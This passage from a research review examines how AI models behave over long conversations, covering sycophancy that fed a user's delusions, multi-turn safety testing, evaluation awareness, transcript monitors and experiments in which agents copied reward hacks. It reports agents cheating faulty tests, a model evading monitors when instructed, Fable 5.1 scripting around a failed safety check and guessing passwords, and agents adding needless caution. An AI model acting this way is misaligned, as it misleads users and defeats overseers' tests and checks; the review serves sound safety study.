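Other experiments do find more sycophancy in conversation. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), models accepted users' false medical claims in 2 to 3 percent of single-message trials and 6 to 9 percent of trials with several messages. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a user's earlier interactions often increases sycophancy, though the effect depends on the kind of sycophancy and context.

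These results are compatible if pressure matters more than length. A user who repeats a false claim gives the model several chances to yield, whereas 100 extra messages in a log may contain no disagreement. Adding pressure doesn't always increase sycophancy, however. In *Why LLMs Give In*, several fake sources raised sycophancy from 1.99 to 3.08 percent in single messages but lowered it from 8.69 to 5.67 percent in longer exchanges.

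A model may also keep agreeing with a user once it has given in. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) cites an experiment by Fanous and colleagues (2025) in which models that had yielded to a user often went on agreeing in later turns. Agreement could therefore start a delusional theme, and the model's tendency to build on its own replies could maintain it. Most tests are too short to track this over a long conversation. *SPINE* (2026) extends testing to 25 turns, with each new challenge written in response to the model's last reply, but Brooks and ChatGPT had more than 5,000 exchanges.

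### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different result when one part of the conversation changes.

| Explanation | What to change | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| The model persists in a theme | Replace its earlier replies with neutral ones | It endorses the idea less often |
| The model agrees with the latest message | Rewrite that message to reject the idea | It drops the idea at once |
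| The user persists | Have the user talk to a neutral partner instead | The user raises the idea again |

Researchers can make the first two changes in existing transcripts without involving anyone vulnerable, but nobody has yet published results for both on the same set of delusional conversations. Even with both changes, the user's latest message should reject the idea outright. If the user instead asks for reassurance, as Brooks did, researchers can't tell whether the model is persisting with the idea or agreeing with the user.

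The third change is harder. Mehta and colleagues argue that it would be unethical to vary a chatbot's behaviour with people at risk of delusions. *AI Psychosis* (2026) instead uses simulated users, built from real people's Reddit posts, who talk to a model for 34 turns, so researchers can change the chatbot while keeping the user's starting point the same. But software generates these users, so they may not persist as a person would. Logs could provide some evidence if they show whether users bring up the idea in new chats with the product's memory feature off.

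### What developers changed

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025, that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI had already introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions. Anthropic told the New York Times that it was working to have Claude treat users' theories critically and express concern about grandiose thoughts.

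According to The Decoder, OpenAI later updated GPT-5 and reported that the new version gave 39 to 52 percent fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o and was over 95 percent reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced training to recognise risks that emerge gradually. It also introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations.

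In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, these changes increased safe responses by 50 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent in cases of harm to others. The company doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50 percent increase could be from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90. The work also doesn't cover delusions like Brooks's, in which the user may never mention harming anyone.

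*DelusionEval* independently tested GPT-5.4 and found that it still did worse with longer histories. But the tests used the API, without any extra protections that ChatGPT adds, and OpenAI has since moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.5 Instant.

### Users who push against a refusal

A user can also exploit the influence of earlier messages by escalating gradually over many turns, which can weaken a model's refusals. Brooks, by contrast, was asking the model to check his ideas, and its replies misled him.

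Refusals can persist too, as Yang and colleagues found with ambiguous requests. This protects against someone who rewords a dangerous request until it sounds innocent, but it can also frustrate someone with a legitimate question. If the assistant in the dinner example has declined to discuss wine and heart medication, it may become too cautious when asked whether a sauce contains alcohol.

OpenAI designed its safety summaries to keep ChatGPT cautious, so an ordinary-looking request can get a more careful answer if the user showed signs of wanting to hurt someone earlier. In OpenAI's tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. But the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and an inaccurate one could lead ChatGPT to refuse a harmless request in a different conversation. The average preference might not show this problem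 because few people have inaccurate summaries.

### Is it manipulation if nobody intends it?

A user who deliberately wears down a model's refusal is trying to manipulate it in the ordinary sense of the word. It is less clear whether a chatbot manipulates a user when neither the model nor its developer intends the result.

Some researchers use the word "manipulation" for the effect. OpenAI and MIT researchers studying users' emotional well-being warned that an emotionally engaging chatbot "risks manipulating" people, according to heise online's *OpenAI study*. In their study of chat logs, Moore and colleagues write of "conversational tactics" that accompany longer conversations "regardless of stated intents". They also cite research that describes companion apps' responses to users who try to leave as emotional manipulation.

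Dohnány and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe the same events without the word. They attribute them to a feedback loop between chatbots' behavioural tendencies and people's cognitive biases. A chatbot that tends to agree and a person who tends to look for confirmation can strengthen a false belief together without either intending it. This account describes the mechanism better, but it can make the harm seem accidental, even though a company chose how to train the chatbot.

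Whether ChatGPT's cliffhangers are better described as misleading or manipulative depends partly on why the model writes them. Jared Moore, who worked on both the log studies and *DelusionEval*, told the New York Times that they might come from the thrillers and film scripts in its training data, or from OpenAI optimising for engagement. OpenAI's Andrea Vallone replied that the company optimises for retention, meaning that it wants people to return regularly but not to stay for hours. "Misleading" seems a fair description if the cliffhangers come from thrillers and scripts, but "manipulation" would be easier to defend if training rewarded replies for keeping people talking.

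OpenAI could check whether training rewarded cliffhangers, flattery or claims of a special bond by comparing the rewards for replies with and without them, as it did when it traced the goblins. Outsiders have only the transcripts, which don't show the rewards.

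## Can developers and overseers detect and correct it?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model responded safely to 99.3 percent of single messages that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. When a simulated user continued the conversation, the model behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 60 percent of conversations, with a margin of error of 14 points.

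The first figure is per reply and the second is per conversation, so some gap is expected. If every reply independently had a 99.3 percent chance of being safe, only 60 percent of conversations would still be faultless after about 73 replies. In shorter conversations, something else must also contribute to the gap, such as harder requests, stricter grading or the influence of earlier messages.

Developers now test conversations as well as single replies, but their tests are still weak for very long conversations. Monitoring a model in use can reveal some of what the tests miss. Correcting a model is also difficult, because telling it that something was wrong often works poorly while the wrong example stays in its context.

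### Why short tests miss late behaviour

A short test can miss a behaviour simply because it is rare, as the goblins were. Testers can make up for this by running many short tests, since 20 conversations of five replies contain as many replies as one conversation of 100.

Running more test conversations doesn't help if each one ends before the behaviour has had time to develop. A tester who stopped every conversation between copies of Claude Opus 4 at turn seven would almost never see the spiritual stage.

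An average score can also hide a change late in a conversation. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, found that conversations with nearly the same average score for a behaviour could develop very differently from turn to turn. For example, a model that scores 2 for flattery at every turn has the same average as one that scores 0 in the first half of the conversation and 4 in the second, but only the second pattern suggests that flattery might be a greater problem in longer conversations.

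The audit also found that results differed greatly between a model's programming interface (API) and the chat product. Anthropic's results differ in the same way. The 60 percent figure comes from the API with no system prompt, while the figure was 94 percent on Anthropic's chat site, where a system prompt adds safety instructions.

### How developers test longer conversations

For its multi-turn tests, Anthropic has policy experts describe a user's persona, goals and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 writes that user's messages. Reviewers found that the model being tested sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes "relaxed a line it had already drawn". It usually kept refusing when a user reworded a harmful request about elections. But in one conversation it repeatedly declined to write a list of supporters with made-up identities while describing how someone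 could make one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did better than Opus 5 in multi-turn tests on biological weapons but worse in those on surveillance and influence operations.

OpenAI tests its models with attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several turns. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. This is demanding because a model that resists 99 percent of independent attempts would resist all of 100 attempts only 37 percent of the time. But many attempts are not the same as one long conversation. Other tests in the card are closer to measuring behaviour late in a conversation, because they use conversations in which no single message reveals that the user may intend harm. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both kinds of test.

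Anthropic also runs an automated audit in which one model investigates another across about 4,100 sessions. The investigator can write user messages, insert replies in the tested model's voice, and rewind the conversation. Anthropic lists very long interactions among the audit's blind spots, because it may take many turns to talk a model into misbehaving and compaction can change how the model acts. The audit does simulate compaction, but it covers long interactions less fully.

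The easiest way to test a model in a long conversation is to replay an existing one. Moore and colleagues included up to 350 messages of real conversation history in *DelusionEval*, and Ding and colleagues used a coding session with 1,242 user turns. Both are much shorter than Brooks's conversation.

Anthropic has also tested models by having them take over older real conversations partway through. It reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2 percent of single risky requests but in only 36 percent of these conversations. For Opus 4.5, the figures were 98.6 and 91 percent. The single-request scores differ by less than two points, so testing only single requests would have missed most of the improvement.

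Anthropic uses real sessions sparingly in its audit, partly because the tested model didn't write the earlier replies and partly to avoid tailoring the audit to a few situations.

### Simulated users and suspicious models

A model that plays a user from a written description has a goal and a set of tactics. Real users are often less direct. Brooks, for instance, wanted reassurance and had no plan to make ChatGPT misbehave. A simulated user who works steadily towards a harmful request tests whether the model keeps refusing, but not whether it will go on encouraging someone who is content.

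The tested model may also detect that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure this from the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge model classified 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, and 32 percent of Opus 5's, as cases where the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice.

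cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour. Without one, a good result in a long simulated conversation is hard to interpret. An unnatural user might make the model more careful than it would be with a person, and a longer conversation gives the model more chances to notice.

### What a monitor can use

Monitoring avoids the problem of simulated users because it looks at real conversations. The table compares five signals.

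| Signal | Access needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated spans of text | The model's output | Old ideas in new words, outdated answers |
| Persistence between turns | Conversations with a label on every reply | Whether a habit or a run of similar requests is the cause |
| Activations | The inside of the running model | Behaviour that no detector covers |
| Worsening user sentiment | Users' messages | Harm that the user enjoys or doesn't notice |
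| A judge model's verdict | Transcripts, sometimes with written reasoning | Faults the judge doesn't recognise |

Anyone can search their own chats for repeated text, but that finds only the simplest kind of fixation. Activations can give an earlier warning, as in Duan and colleagues' alarm for loops, but only someone who runs the model can use them. Only the company with the logs can see patterns across many users, as OpenAI did when it counted mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's traffic.

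Detection also has to lead to action. When Adler later ran OpenAI's classifiers on ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, they flagged most of the messages, but it was too late to help Brooks.

### Searching for unhappy users

Most monitors look for a fault that somebody has already described. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), a study from OpenAI, looked for unknown faults through users' reactions. Reasoning models searched past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allowed this, for signs that the user's mood had worsened. The models then checked whether ChatGPT had caused this, quoted the evidence, and grouped similar cases.

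Conversations in which sentiment worsened were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Several of the examples involve persistence. In one, a user felt a strong earthquake and asked where it was centred. Relying on outdated sources, ChatGPT named a different, weaker earthquake and repeated that answer each time the user questioned it. In another, it ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to continue, although the user had said they didn't want it to. Each offer was harmless alone, so a monitor that checked one reply at a time would probably have passed them all.

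Violations can be twice as likely in conversations where sentiment falls and still be rare there. Suppose they occur in 2 percent of those conversations and 1 percent of others, and that sentiment falls in one conversation in ten. Searching only the conversations where sentiment falls would then cover about 18 percent of all violations, and 98 of every 100 conversations searched would contain none. Falling sentiment is useful for deciding where to look first, but its absence is weak evidence that a conversation went well.

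The method is weakest for cases like Brooks's, because he was delighted for most of the three weeks. It found one of Sheahan's own examples by luck. A user had ChatGPT polish messages asking someone for a gift card, which looked like a possible romance scam. The search flagged the conversation because the messages described distress, not because ChatGPT's help had upset the user.

OpenAI uses sentiment only to guide the search and does not train models to improve it. If it did, models could learn to flatter users, and sentiment would then stop revealing the problems the search is meant to find.

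### Can a model judge a long transcript?

The judge in such a system is itself a language model reading a long text, so it may have some of the weaknesses it is supposed to detect, including the loss of reliability that Chroma measured on long inputs. It might also be more likely to pass a message after passing 50 in a row, as models in the running-total experiment became more likely to make a mistake after making earlier ones.

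Sheahan found that stronger models judged the severity of problems more accurately, with GPT-5 doing better than the older o3, and o3 better than o1. GPT-5 also found more of the real problems without raising more false alarms. These results don't show how much accuracy any of the judges loses in a long conversation, because they compare judges rather than transcript lengths. Researchers could measure that loss by placing the same violation in transcripts padded with different amounts of harmless conversation.

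Splitting a long transcript into pieces would give the judge less to read at a time, but some faults are visible only across several pieces. A judge shown two replies at a time would see two polite questions, not the eight repeated offers. It could instead read each piece along with a running list of what the model has already said, offered or refused, though an error in that list would affect every later verdict.

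Model judges may also favour output from their own model family. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

OpenAI's monitors read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, and can alert staff who can stop the agent's work. Monitoring the reasoning could reveal that an agent is relying on an outdated answer before the agent acts on it. But OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when researchers instructed it to. These results matter less for ordinary fixation than for an agent trying to avoid detection, because an agent stuck on an old answer isn't ordinarily trying to hide it.

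### Correcting a model while the mistake is still there

Once someone has found a mistake, starting a new conversation worked better than telling the model about it in Laban and colleagues' experiment. A much larger set of experiments, on cheating, tests what happens when a bad example stays in the conversation but a label or warning marks it as bad.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models, fixing each experiment's design and predictions in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

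When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

This comparison could exaggerate the effect, because cheats will appear in the record more often on problems where cheating is easy. Vaid therefore also planted records to measure the effect of the example itself. Adding a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent in GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 percent in GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent in GPT-5.6 Terra.

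Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against further cheating. Most agents copied a cheat that the automatic check had labelled as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 (34 percent) of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. The table shows how well other corrections worked with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Correction | Label on the cheat | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
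|---|---|---|---|
| Note in the record from an agent that had stopped | Accepted | 96% | 93% |
| Note in the record that the test was faulty | Accepted | 95% | 81% |
| Line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance | Accepted | 96% | 68% |
| Warning in the team chat | None | 64% | 21% |
| One warning, record of six teammates | None | 76% | 15% |
| Two warnings, record of six teammates | None | 76% | 3% |

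A correction can work while the bad example is still in the context, but it works much better if the example hasn't been marked as approved. In a direct comparison, 20 percent of agents cheated after a chat warning when the example of cheating had no label, and 82 percent cheated after the same warning when the example was labeled "accepted".

Training also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for every Claude model or task. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

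### Is it the example or the teammate?

Vaid interprets the results as social influence, in which an accepted cheat shows what the group tolerates. But some of the comparisons suggest that the teammate matters less than the example and the approval. All 84 agents copied the cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 still copied it when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt.

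Approval had an effect even without an example. When agents working alone read one sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. The agents that read the sentence had nobody to imitate, so they probably took it as a sign of what the task really required.

Agents can also learn a method of cheating from the example, because its code passes a test that no honest solution can pass. Unexpectedly, agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. A message in which the cheater recommended its approach made no difference, which suggests that peer pressure was not the main cause.

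In the experiment where Vaid checked this, every agent that cheated wrote its own code. The agents were spreading a kind of behaviour and were not stuck in anything like a verbatim loop. This is closer to carryover, except that the earlier example usually came from another agent.

The cheating also carried over to new tasks. Agents solved one problem with a record that either showed an accepted cheat or was empty, then received a second problem with an empty record. When the same conversation continued, 70 percent of the agents that had seen the accepted cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32 percent of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. The carryover therefore depended mostly on the full conversation rather than the notes.

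Even so, cheating didn't always carry over to the next problem. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. Cheating spread on the first problem, where 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

### Mistakes stored outside the conversation

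A similar case arose unplanned at Google DeepMind, where 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematical problems. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that one agent found a flaw in the system that checked their proofs. The software automatically shared every accepted proof in a common library, so the trick spread. Other agents objected, but nobody was actively monitoring the complaints channel. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the first agent had also saved the trick in its memory for future runs.

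Starting a new conversation would not have removed either copy. Anthropic's staff found a smaller example while monitoring a near-final version of Fable 5.1. When a safety check stopped working, the model wrote a script to work around such failures and saved it as a reusable skill. Whoever corrects an agent has to check its notes, shared files and saved tools as well as its transcript.

Habits in the weights need a different remedy. During Fable 5.1's training, Anthropic found that some exercises rewarded the model for guessing passwords at login screens. The model then also guessed passwords in exercises that didn't reward it for doing so. Anthropic removed the faulty exercises from future training runs, which helps later models but leaves the habit in Fable 5.1.

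### What to delete and what to keep

Deleting a bad example along with its correction may help if the example would otherwise keep its influence, and clearing old history did help many of the agents in Wan and colleagues' tests. But if the example was a cheat that exploited a faulty test, deletion can also remove the record that someone rejected it. The agent still has the faulty test, so it may find the same cheat again. Vaid names removing rejected cheats from the record as a question for future research.

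A compromise is to replace the example with a short, truthful note about what went wrong, like the notes that helped Pakhomov and colleagues' agents. The note should probably describe the rule but not the method of cheating, since an agent can learn the method even from an attempt that was rejected.

Developers can't always edit earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, warns that a request can fail if it sends back the model's earlier reasoning after the developer has changed the system prompt or an earlier message. Developers can put new instructions in the latest turn instead, but the old material remains in the conversation.

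The same guide has a section on caution that builds up, in which agents ask for approval they don't need or hold back from routine work. But reviewers of Fable 5.1 had complained that it relaxed limits it had already set. A developer who made the model less attached to everything it had said earlier might reduce the excess caution but also make the model more likely to relax its limits. The model has to maintain refusals, safety warnings and standing instructions, including the three-sentence limit in the dinner example, while still updating details such as the number of guests as soon as the user changes them.

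Software can treat different kinds of content in a conversation differently if somebody labels them. It could keep the user's standing instructions and the reasons for any refusal word for word, update facts when they change, and drop the model's failed attempts. Anything removed from the model's context should stay in a separate log for overseers. OpenAI's judge could identify the eight repeated offers as a pattern only because all eight were still in the transcript.
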